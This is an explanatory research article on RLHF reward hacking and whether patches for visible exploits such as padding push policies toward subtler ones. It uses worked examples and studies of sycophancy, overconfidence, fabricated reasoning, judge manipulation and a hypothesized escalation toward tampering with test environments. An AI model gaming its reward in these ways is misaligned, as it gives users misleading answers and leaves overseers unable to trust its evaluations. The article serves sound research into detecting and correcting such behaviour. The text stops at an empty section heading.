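# Does Patching Visible Exploits in Human-Feedback Training Push Models Toward Subtler Ones?

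## Visible exploits, their patches, and three claims about what happens next

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model on those comparisons to score new answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method suits tasks such as giving advice or writing a story, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

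The best-known weakness of human-feedback training is that its scores partly reflect length, tidy formatting, agreement with the user, and a confident tone rather than quality alone. Training amplifies whatever raises the score, and developers then fix the faults they notice. Researchers disagree about whether such a fix removes a fault or replaces it with one that is harder to see. Their disagreement involves several claims that need different evidence.

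### The training loop

The second model, the reward model, is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The reward model is fitted only to which answer won, not to the rater's reasons. If longer answers won more often in the comparisons, the model can fit many of the choices by giving longer answers higher scores.

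Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers, scores them and shifts the policy toward the better ones in small steps. It uses clipping to stop pushing on an answer once its probability has moved past a set ratio. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of compared answers without a separate reward model, so the reward stays implicit.

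Most pipelines also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective, which the policy maximizes:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The KL penalty is this divergence weighted by β. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small β lets training move it further to raise the score.

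Best-of-n sampling is a form of optimization that changes no weights. The developer samples n answers from the model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raising n applies more optimization pressure, much as longer training does, and the resulting divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n.

### Why the score is only a proxy

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized against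 the proxies with PPO and best-of-n, and tracked the gold score throughout.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the gain in gold score under best-of-n followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

This curve peaks at d = a/2b, and the gain is back to zero at d = a/b. The researchers chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. A similar formula, with log d in place of the second d, fitted the reinforcement learning results. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score, and its effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend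 on their settings.

They use answer length to explain the fall. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons used to fit the reward model, the model will score longer answers higher without limit, including at lengths nobody compared. Or if informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces long answers that may not be informative. The researchers had seen this problem in practice, in policies that wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

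No human judged anything in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so it could not capture the effect of labellers choosing answers that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues call this a separate source of over-optimization and the main limitation of their work.

They also found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They derive it for a simplified world in which each answer's true quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Taken at face value and without its constants,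 it implies that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by about a tenth. If more labels of the same kind help so little, a fix aimed at one known fault looks attractive.

### One prompt, four answers

An invented example helps with the vocabulary. A user writes that a pot of cooked rice stood on the counter overnight, and asks whether reheating will make it safe to eat. It will not. The bacterium *Bacillus cereus* can survive cooking as spores, multiply at room temperature and leave behind a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Suppose the policy produces four answers:

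- The padded answer reaches the right advice after two paragraphs about storing grains, then adds a bulleted list of kitchen tips and a summary.
- The flattering answer praises the user for thinking about food safety, agrees that reheating is a sensible plan, and mentions the risk in passing.
- The overconfident answer states flatly that heating the rice until it steams kills the bacteria and makes it completely safe.
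- The good answer tells the user to throw the rice away, gives the reason in a sentence, and adds that rice keeps if it goes into the fridge soon after cooking.

Length, list formatting, agreement and expressed confidence are surface features, which are measurable properties of an answer that can raise its score without raising its quality. An exploit is a behaviour that raises the score without raising quality, and this phenomenon is usually called reward hacking. The flattering answer shows sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. The overconfident answer shows a gap between verbalized confidence, the certainty a model puts into words or numbers, and how often the model is right.

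Some of these are easier for a rater to catch than others. A rater can spot padding at a glance without knowing anything about food safety, though they may still prefer the padded answer. Flattery is easy to notice in someone else's conversation, but probably harder for the person being praised. To catch the overconfident answer, the rater has to know about the toxin or look it up, because a wrong answer can sound as firm as a right one.

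Now give the four answers scores, also invented, and subtract one point for every 100 words.

| Answer | Words | Reward model's score | Score after the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 300 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Flattering | 80 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Overconfident | 40 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Good | 60 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

Best-of-4 picks the padded answer before the penalty and the overconfident one after it. The penalty worked as its designer intended, but the user now gets short, dangerous advice instead of long, correct advice. This outcome depends on one made-up number. If the reward model had scored the overconfident answer 5.8, the good answer would have ranked first after the penalty. The example therefore can't show what real reward models and policies do, which has to be measured.

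### Three places to put a patch

A patch is any change to the reward, the data or the evaluation that aims to stop one named exploit.

In the length penalty tested in *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the policy's reward is the reward model's score minus α times the number of tokens (the word-pieces a model writes in), where α is a constant the developer tunes. The reward model is unchanged, so its score still depends on length, and the penalty offsets that. Chen and Zhu's group preferred to repair the reward model by training one output to follow length and another to be independent of it, then using only the second to train the policy.

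Some patches act earlier in training, by changing the data. A developer who finds that a reward model favours agreement can add comparisons in which the preferred answer corrects a user's mistake and the rejected one goes along with it, then refit the model. The developer hopes the reward model will generalize to kinds of flattery the examples don't cover. Developers can also train the policy directly on similar examples.

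The remaining place to apply a patch is the evaluation. Researchers often compare chatbots by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, frequently another language model, prefers one system's answer to another's. These judges also favour longer answers, and some open models rose on the AlpacaEval leaderboard by writing more. A length-controlled win rate corrects for the difference in length. Chen and Zhu's group did something similar by plotting win scores against average length and comparing training methods at the same length. This kind of patch leaves the training reward unchanged, but developers stop preferring models that won by writing more.

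### Displacement, concealment and net loss

People who say that patches "just push the problem elsewhere" may mean any of three things.

Displacement occurs when patching one exploit causes another to grow. If a policy becomes more overconfident after a length penalty, the penalty may have caused the rise, or longer training or a weaker KL penalty may have produced it anyway. Telling these apart takes a pair of training runs that differ only in the patch, with measurements of off-target features, the surface features the patch did not aim at. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for much the same thing, but its test is broader. It counts a shift in either direction in any off-target feature as redirection, and reserves the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where true quality fails to improve.

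Concealment is the further claim that the exploit that grows is harder to detect than the one patched. Human raters may miss an exploit, as they might with the overconfident rice answer. An exploit may also not show up on a fixed test set, meaning answers collected in advance on which developers check a reward model, because the patched policy writes answers unlike those in the set. When Lamparth and colleagues call substitution "invisible", they mean that it doesn't show up on a fixed test set. A person reading the new policy's answers might notice the change at once. Evidence of one kind of concealment is not evidence of the other, and the popular worry about increasingly subtle manipulation depends on concealment from humans.

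Net loss is the claim that training with the patch produces worse answers than the same training without it. Displacement can happen without net loss, since a policy that swaps a lot of padding for a little overconfidence may still serve users better. A patch can also cause net loss without displacement, for example when a length penalty cuts explanation that readers needed and no other exploit grows. Displacement, with or without net loss, can also happen without concealment, because the new exploit may be just as conspicuous as the old one, as when bulleted lists replace long paragraphs.

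### Where the disagreement lies

The designers of debiasing methods hold that an exploit has an identifiable cause in the reward and that removing the cause improves the policy. Chen and Zhu's group say they aim to solve the length problem at its root, and they cite as evidence that their method achieves a better trade-off between win score and length than tuning and penalties did. They treat length as a good indicator of how much reward hacking occurs, so on their view a policy that wins more at equal length has been hacking less.

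Lamparth and colleagues argue that "removing a feature from the reward does not remove the pressure to exploit it". Surface features partly indicate quality and correlate with one another, so when a patch suppresses one, optimization shifts to the rest. They want anyone who claims a successful patch to measure off-target features in the optimized policy's answers. They think developers will have to keep correcting learned rewards round by round in any case, but they do not conclude that patching is hopeless.

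Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that exploits will keep coming and that the sensible response is to penalize them as they appear. They doubt that any reward model, or combination of them, can stay free of exploits through a whole training run. They still want to keep reward models, because these can capture preferences that are hard to write down as rules. In their system, a separate language model reads the policy's answers during training and writes new penalties. They acknowledge that it can catch only exploits that already show in those answers.

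A fourth group thinks that patching a flawed objective is the wrong kind of fix. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. The programmers find it planning to administer heroin and add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to drugs not yet on any list, then to paying humans to administer them. A penalty removes one option, and the next-best option is probably a close neighbour that the penalty just fails to cover. The argument holds only if the system searches for whatever satisfies its criterion, there are too many options for anyone to list the neighbours, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. Arbital recommends limiting a system to approved kinds of action instead of adding to a list of forbidden ones. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* extends the argument from added restrictions to modified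 rewards.

Wang and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a machine-learning perspective. They think a single score cannot capture everything people care about in an answer, and that ad-hoc patches are insufficient because each exploit is one instance of this general gap.

One commenter on the Arbital page accepted the diagnosis but doubted that it applied widely, because he thought nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes some goal minus an ad hoc penalty. RLHF with a length penalty is fairly close to such a system, although its goal is fitted to human comparisons and the KL penalty limits how far training can move the model from its starting point.

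*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes a broader version of the argument. It accepts that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works in most technical fields, as long as people can see the problems. Writers who share this view argue that training on human approval makes problems harder to see, which would stop this process from working. Their critics respond that the same training fixes some problems and hides others, to varying degrees.

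## What the mathematics of reward optimization predicts

The idea that a blocked exploit returns in another form has been stated informally and, since 2026, formally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, described the informal version on Arbital under the name "nearest unblocked strategy". The argument is that penalizing one strategy leaves a close neighbour as the next-best option, but it can't be used to predict how close that neighbour will be or whether it will do more harm.

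### A precedent in image classifiers

Researchers measured a similar effect in image classifiers before anyone formalized it for language models. A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that matches the label in its training images but not elsewhere. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The classifier must label each car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The researchers pasted each car onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and placed an object beside it, such as a fire plug or a cow. The background matched the car type in 95% of the training images, and the object independently matched it at the same rate.

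A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 97.6% on images with the same mix as the training set. Its accuracy dropped by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was, and by 69.2 points when both were.

Li's group then tried four methods that use labels to remove a known shortcut, but supplied labels for only one of the two shortcuts. Every method reduced reliance on the labelled shortcut and increased reliance on the other. The most extreme result came from a method that discards training images until the groups are balanced. When given labels only for the object, it eliminated the accuracy drop caused by misleading objects, but the drop caused by misleading backgrounds rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

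In the same experiment, however, all four methods beat ordinary training on images where both cues were misleading, whichever labels they had. One method, given only background labels, classified about 70% of those images correctly, against 29% for ordinary training. The patched classifiers relied more on the remaining cue but still did better on these images, which were the hardest. They did worse than ordinary training on images where only the unlabelled cue was misleading.

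The effect also depended on how much the designers knew about the shortcuts. With labels for both shortcuts, all four methods reduced every accuracy drop, although the image-discarding method got only 71.1% right on ordinary images. Li and colleagues also built a classifier that has a separate final layer for each known type of shortcut and needs no shortcut labels on individual images. It kept 96.7% accuracy, and its largest accuracy drop was 5.9 points. On ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs, suppressing one shortcut in a standard network increased reliance on another by a factor of at most about 1.3.

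Earlier work did not offer a theory of the effect, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) still lists one as missing. A theory for language models would have to account for the fact that a policy writes the answers that the reward model scores, whereas a classifier labels images it is given. Patching the reward therefore changes which answers the policy writes.

### The trained policy as a reweighted starting model

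The KL-penalized objective has a known best solution, and Lamparth and colleagues build on it. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, R is the reward model's score and ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled to add up to one. Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. At β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7. A real training run stops after a limited number of steps, so it only approaches this solution.

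The four invented answers about leftover rice show how the formula behaves. Suppose β = 1 and the starting model gives each answer a probability of 25%. The table compares the trained policy under the original scores, the length penalty of one point per 100 words, and a ban on padded answers.

| Answer | No patch | Length penalty | Ban on padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 66% | 15% | 0% |
| Flattering | 9% | 18% | 27% |
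| Overconfident | 15% | 44% | 44% |
| Good | 10% | 24% | 29% |

Both patches make the dangerous overconfident answer and the good answer more common. The ban multiplies the probability of every remaining answer by the same factor, about three, because it doesn't change their odds relative to one another. Unlike the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy, the formula does not favour answers that resemble the blocked one. Those answers gain most of the freed probability only if they already had high scores or were common in the starting model, which is often true of answers similar to a popular exploit.

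### What comparisons leave undetermined

The reward in this formula comes from people's comparisons, which do not fully determine it. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on score differences, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of its predictions. The trained policy also stays the same, because its formula weighs each answer only against other answers to the same prompt.

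Correlated features cause more trouble. Suppose the longer answer in every comparison is also more complete, by the same margin. A reward model that gives two points for length fits these comparisons as well as one that gives two points for completeness, or one point for each. More such comparisons cannot separate the three models. Their scores differ only when a policy starts writing long, incomplete answers. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports the same obstacle for classifiers. Two causal accounts can fit one training set but imply that different cues will still work elsewhere, and choosing between them requires outside information.

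A developer who declares length a bias supplies that outside information. The comparisons cannot confirm this claim, and it may be partly wrong, since longer answers are sometimes better because they cover more.

Rankings constrain the trained policy even less. If one reward model's scores are exactly double another's, the two rank all responses the same way. But doubling the scores has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β, so the two models produce different policies from the same starting point.

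### Subtracting one feature

Lamparth and colleagues treat a patch as a subtraction. The developer picks a list of features and finds the weighted sum of them that best approximates the reward model's scores on a fixed test set. The weight on length is the reward model's reliance on length, and the patch subtracts that weight times the length from every score. The patched reward has no reliance on length on that test set, so a check for it there passes automatically. Its reliance on the other features there is unchanged. A length penalty with a hand-picked coefficient has the same form.

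A small example shows what the subtraction does to a policy. It uses the kind of idealized world in which Lamparth and colleagues work out their cases, with numbers chosen for simplicity. Answers vary in length, confidence and quality, and the starting model's answers follow a bell curve on each, with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality is all that users care about, but the reward model adds up all three:

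score = length + confidence + quality

With β = 1, the trained policy has the same bell curve moved to a new centre. The new mean of each feature equals its covariance with the score, meaning how strongly the two rise and fall together in the starting model's answers. Suppose confident answers tend to be shorter, because hedging takes words (covariance −0.5). Suppose longer answers are slightly better (0.2), and confidence has nothing to do with quality (0). The trained policy's means are then

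- length: 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7
- confidence: −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5
- quality: 0.2 + 0 + 1 = 1.2

The developer then removes the length term, leaving score = confidence + quality. Mean length drops to −0.3, as intended, but confidence doubles to 1.0 and quality slips to 1.0. The reward for confidence is unchanged. Confidence rises because the length term had been holding it down by favouring long answers that hedge.

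Changing only the covariance to +0.5, so that confident answers tend to be longer, reverses the side effect. The unpatched policy then has a mean confidence of 1.5, and removing the length term lowers it to 1.0. Since the reward model and the patch are the same in both versions, the starting model's correlations determine whether the patch raises or lowers confidence.

In this idealized case, removing a length term with weight a changes the mean of any other feature by −a/β times that feature's covariance with length. For any answer distribution and reward function, the formula for the trained policy implies the same rule for a small patch, with the covariance taken across the current policy's answers to the same prompt. A developer could therefore estimate the direction of a side effect before patching by sampling answers from the policy and measuring this covariance.

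Lamparth and colleagues measured one such correlation, though in released models rather than in a policy about to be patched. They collected 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other users. After controlling for model and prompt, responses that a language model labelled as siding with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others. By the rule above, a length penalty would push such models toward siding with the user. When the researchers separately asked for a yes-or-no verdict, the link between verdict and length was too weak to be reliable, so the prediction depends on how one measures sycophancy.

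### Pressure is not conserved

In the example, removing the length term brings the policy closer to the starting model. The KL distance between them is half the variance of the score, divided by β squared. It falls from 1.2 to 1.0 when confident answers are shorter, and from 2.2 to 1.0 when they are longer. The patched reward varies less from answer to answer, so the same β allows less movement away from the starting model. This differs from how people who expect displacement often describe optimization pressure, as a fixed amount that shifts to other exploits when one is blocked.

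Removing a term from the reward can also move the policy further from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the length term has a weight of 0.5 and length is negatively correlated with both other features. Removing that term raises the variance of the score from 1.25 to 2.0, which increases the distance at β = 1.

Part of any before-and-after difference therefore comes from a change in optimization strength, which the developer could have made without a patch. To remove that part, one can lower β after the patch until the KL distance matches that of the unpatched run. The table gives the results.

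| Starting model | Reward | Length | Confidence | Quality | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers shorter | All three terms | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| | No length term, same β | −0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| | No length term, same KL distance | −0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| Confident answers longer | All three terms | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 2.2 |
| | No length term, same β | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
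| | No length term, same KL distance | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.2 |

When confident answers are shorter, comparing at the same distance instead of the same β halves the loss of quality and makes the rise in confidence a little larger, so displacement still occurs under this stricter comparison. When confident answers are longer, the patch lowers quality by 0.2 points at the same β but raises it by nearly 0.3 at the same distance, with confidence almost unchanged.

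Neither comparison is correct in general. A developer who leaves β alone after adding a penalty will get the same-β result. Many training pipelines rescale rewards to a steady spread in each batch, which works against the loss of spread from a patch. Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the patched reward to its old spread on the test set, so that any remaining drift reflects the change of direction. In this example, if the test answers come from the starting model, their correction gives the same result as matching the KL distance.

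The example also shows what several rounds of patching can do, at least when the list of faults is complete. For the starting model whose confident answers are shorter, with the KL distance held at 1.2, quality is 1.20 with no patch and falls to 1.10 when the developer removes the length term. If the developer then removes the confidence term as well, so that the reward is quality alone, quality rises to 1.55. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in UrbanCars, where labels for one shortcut increased reliance on the other, but labels for both reduced reliance on each. A developer who has removed only some of the faults can't tell from this arithmetic whether the next patch will help.

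### Six outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues sort patches by how the trained policy's true quality changed and whether its mean for any spurious off-target feature moved. They call a feature spurious when true quality does not depend on it among test answers that match on every other listed feature.

In the example, changing only the starting model's covariances can produce every combination. The score, the patch and β = 1 are the same in each row below.

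| Outcome | Length–confidence covariance | Length–quality covariance | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Success with side effects | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Substitution also covers cases where an off-target feature changes and quality stays exactly the same. "No effect" means that neither quality nor the off-target features change, although the answers still get shorter.

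Overcorrection has two possible causes. The patch may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. Or the patched feature may carry real information about quality, in which case weakening the patch only reduces the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying the patch at several partial strengths to see whether any improves true quality. None does in the overcorrection row above, because quality falls in proportion to the strength of the patch.

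In the remaining case, the outcome depends on the test set. This happens when the reward model's score is a curved function of length, so a developer's estimate of the weight on length varies with the answers tested. Lamparth and colleagues worked through an example in which the score falls with length among very short answers and rises with length among the rest. On a test set centred on the starting model's typical length, the estimated weight was 1.0. Subtracting length from the reward at that weight lowered true quality by 0.10.

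With the test set centred on answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimated weight was about −1.4. Subtracting a negative weight rewards length, so a patch meant to cancel a length bias became a length bonus. Quality rose by 0.14 because longer answers were slightly better in the simulation. The two cases differed only in the choice of test answers.

### Why a fixed test set cannot separate them

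Lamparth and colleagues prove two theorems about detecting these outcomes. In the negative one, they show that no score computed on a fixed test set can, in general, separate success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the evaluator knows the reward model's scores before and after the patch, every feature on the list, and the true quality of each test answer, which is more than any real evaluator knows. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, style-controlled accuracy and any combination of such measures.

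The proof keeps the test set, the reward model, the patch and β fixed, and varies only the starting model. The numbers computed on the test set don't depend on the starting model, so they are identical in every case. The trained policies differ because each is a reweighted copy of its own starting model. The proof uses four starting models with different correlations, so the same patch has four different outcomes. In the first four rows of the table above, for example, a developer who saw only the shared test set would get the same results for every row.

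The result relies on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting model. Reward-model benchmarks normally meet this condition, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. A developer who samples the test answers from the starting model, and knows β and the true quality of each answer, can use the formula for the trained policy to get around the theorem. Weighting each answer by exp(score/β) turns averages over the starting model's answers into averages over the trained policy's. This becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few high-scoring answers carry nearly all the weight.

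A test that records only rankings misses part of a patch's effect. Patches change the spread of the scores as well as their order, and the spread affects how far training moves the policy. Two reward models with the same ranking accuracy on the right answers can therefore produce different policies.

According to the positive theorem, the outcomes can be told apart by measuring three sets of answers: the test set, answers from the policy trained without the patch, and answers from the policy trained with it. This nearly restates the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes between the two trained policies, but it shows which data to collect. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to run best-of-n or a short training run against at least two starting models of different origin. They want reports to include correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as the spread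 of the scores before and after the patch. They surveyed 30 published patches and found none with enough reported data to certify success.

The negative theorem does not apply to leaderboards that compare whole chatbots, because these score answers that the policies wrote. A rise in win rate on them is some evidence that quality improved. But the leaderboards Lamparth and colleagues discuss do not report off-target features, so a success would look the same with or without side effects.

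### How much the theorems support

Both theorems are about what can happen. The negative theorem needs only one set of four starting models, and it doesn't show how often real patches lead to each outcome. In one real case, a training run by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made a small model overconfident. Estimating those frequencies would take many more such cases.

Lamparth and colleagues' definitions also make a clean success hard to achieve. In the idealized setting, clean success requires a covariance of exactly zero between length and confidence, because any other value shifts average confidence. The researchers therefore ignore changes smaller than a tolerance, which by default is a multiple of the measurement's standard error. Larger experiments have smaller standard errors, so the same small drift can count as noise in a small study and as a side effect in a large one.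 Checking several features without adjusting for the number of checks raises the false alarm rate further. The researchers acknowledge and accept this because they would rather flag a harmless patch than miss a substitution. They also offer a tolerance based on effect size, which seems better for judging whether users would notice a change.

But the definition can undercount redirection toward features that are partly informative. If a feature contributes something to quality on the test set, as length often does, Lamparth and colleagues classify it as relevant, and a patch that pushes the policy toward it does not count as redirection. A developer who patched list formatting and got much longer answers might therefore record no redirection.

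The bigger problem for the popular worry is that the definition of substitution ignores whether the off-target feature rises or falls. In Lamparth and colleagues' simulation to check their formulas, both substitution cases have a covariance of +0.5 between the targeted feature and the other spurious one, and the patch lowers the other feature by about 0.16. If the targeted feature were length and the other were confidence, the patched policy would be shorter and less confident, and the label would still be substitution. Displacement, where the other feature rises, requires a negative covariance. At a fixed β, net loss also requires a positive covariance between length and quality. If each covariance were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other, a quarter of patches would produce both displacement and net loss, but there is no particular reason to expect that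 of real models.

A more basic limitation of the bell-curve model is that mean quality keeps rising as β shrinks for every reward in the tables above, whereas the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment eventually fell. This suggests that correlations measured near the starting model become unreliable as training moves further from it. The idealized results are most trustworthy for gentle training, and they show that a patch can backfire even there, without the extreme optimization usually associated with Goodhart's law.

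### Concealment needs an extra premise

None of this mathematics accounts for how easily people notice a feature. The formula for the trained policy contains only scores, starting probabilities and β. If the feature labeled confidence in the worked example were bulleted lists instead, with the same numbers, the patch would shift the model from long answers to conspicuous formatting. Deriving that exploits become subtler therefore requires an assumption about the people doing the patching.

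One such premise is that developers patch what they notice. Suppose a policy has ten exploits, and developers see six of them and remove those six without affecting the rest. Developers can't see any of the remaining four, so the typical surviving exploit is harder to detect than the typical original. This happens without displacement, since none of the four has grown. Displacement would make matters worse, but only where the invisible exploits are negatively correlated with the visible ones in the policy's answers. Whether they are has to be measured for each pair of features.

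Wang and colleagues instead argue that because one score has to stand for many values, very different answers can receive the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that resembles one. They hypothesize that policies escalate from exploiting surface features to fabricating reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with the test environment. Their explanation for why policies drift toward the bad answers depends on those answers being easier to produce.

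Under the KL-penalized formula, two answers to the same prompt with the same score keep the same relative odds they had in the starting model. Equal scores therefore don't shift those odds toward the fabricated proof. It becomes the more common of the two only if the starting model already wrote it more often, which is plausible for hard problems and less so for easy ones. Training makes both more common at the expense of answers with lower scores, including honest admissions that the model could not find a proof.

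The positive theorem offers little help against this kind of failure because it assumes that someone can measure the true quality of the trained policies' answers. If raters cannot tell the fabricated proof from the valid one, they will record no loss of quality, and the patch will appear to have worked. The list of features has a similar gap. Lamparth and colleagues say that a clean result rules out substitution among the measured features, but an exploit that nobody has thought of is not on the list.

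## Tests of repaired reward models on fixed and selected answers

Researchers can measure a patch's side effects with the least compute by scoring fixed answers, without training a policy. They write pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as a concise and a padded version of the same correct solution, and record which answer in each pair the reward model scores higher. They then repair the reward model and score the same pairs again. Because the two answers share their content, a consistent gap in score comes from the feature.

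Any policy trained on a repaired reward model could still exploit a bias that survives the repair. Tests on fixed answers cannot show that it will, because that also depends on which answers the policy tends to write. Some studies partly address this by using best-of-n selection on answers that a language model produced.

### Biases in recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three share the Skywork-Reward-V2 training recipe, and one of these led the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy test, when the paper appeared. The fourth is a recent AllenAI model, and the fifth is an older one built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder.

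To test the effect of length, they used school maths problems, whose solutions can be padded without becoming less correct. They had a language model solve each problem 100 times, kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong one (184 words), and had the same model pad the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that ignores padding should choose the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded. The DeBERTa model performed at chance on the unpadded pairs but usually chose the correct solution once it was padded.

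Several newer models erred the other way, choosing the wrong solution more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The direction of the bias also depends on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models biased against long solutions in maths, still gave higher scores to longer answers on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A developer who relied on either test alone could make the bias worse on the other kind of prompt.

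To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored flatly stated wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. In the leftover-rice example, this bias would favour the overconfident answer.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. A Skywork model had the lowest rate and DeBERTa the highest, with the AllenAI model at 58%.

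Fein and colleagues also report two biases that earlier work had not described in reward models. Scores depended on an answer's position in a list of options, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. They also depended on how typical a text was of one language model's writing compared with that of nine others. This second correlation was weak on average (about 0.1) but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

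Some surviving biases would be harder for a reader to spot than padding. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of Skywork-Llama-8B in which the auditors rewrote answers without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 of the 17 attributes tested even though a strong language-model judge disfavoured them. These included triple spaces between words, which anyone can see, but also invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official, which a reader would have to check. The auditors caution that a policy need not learn a bias just because the reward model has it.

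### Removing one direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues repaired these models without retraining them. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over padded correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction for length. With p standing for that direction, scaled to length one, the repair replaces h with

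h − α(p · h)p

At α = 1, this removes the component of h along p, and the final layer computes the score from the rest. The method works for any feature for which a developer can collect contrasting examples.

On the maths problems, the repair narrowed the score gap between padded and shorter answers, whether a model had scored the padded ones higher or lower. On RewardBench 2, it cut the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the effect of answer position in three.

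The repair's strength needed tuning for each model. In one test, the researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred label matched the answer's correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. Full removal probably hurt the Llama model because its response to stated confidence already carried useful information, which was removed along with the bias.

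The method failed on sycophancy, as no setting reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. Fein and colleagues conclude that in these models agreement lies along the same direction as signals the reward model needs. They also think that sensitivity to writing style is too entangled with content for one direction to capture. These results give some support to the worry that patching visible exploits leads to subtler ones, since length bias, which readers notice, was easy to repair, while bias toward agreement, which they may not notice, was resistant. But hedging was also easy to repair, and overconfidence is among the harder exploits for a rater to catch.

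Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repairs and 69.3% with all of them combined. The researchers call this non-inferior, meaning statistically unlikely to be more than five points worse. They chose five points to match the spread among the leaderboard's top five models, which is a loose standard because a repair could pass while erasing most of the leading model's lead.

### What a repair did to other features

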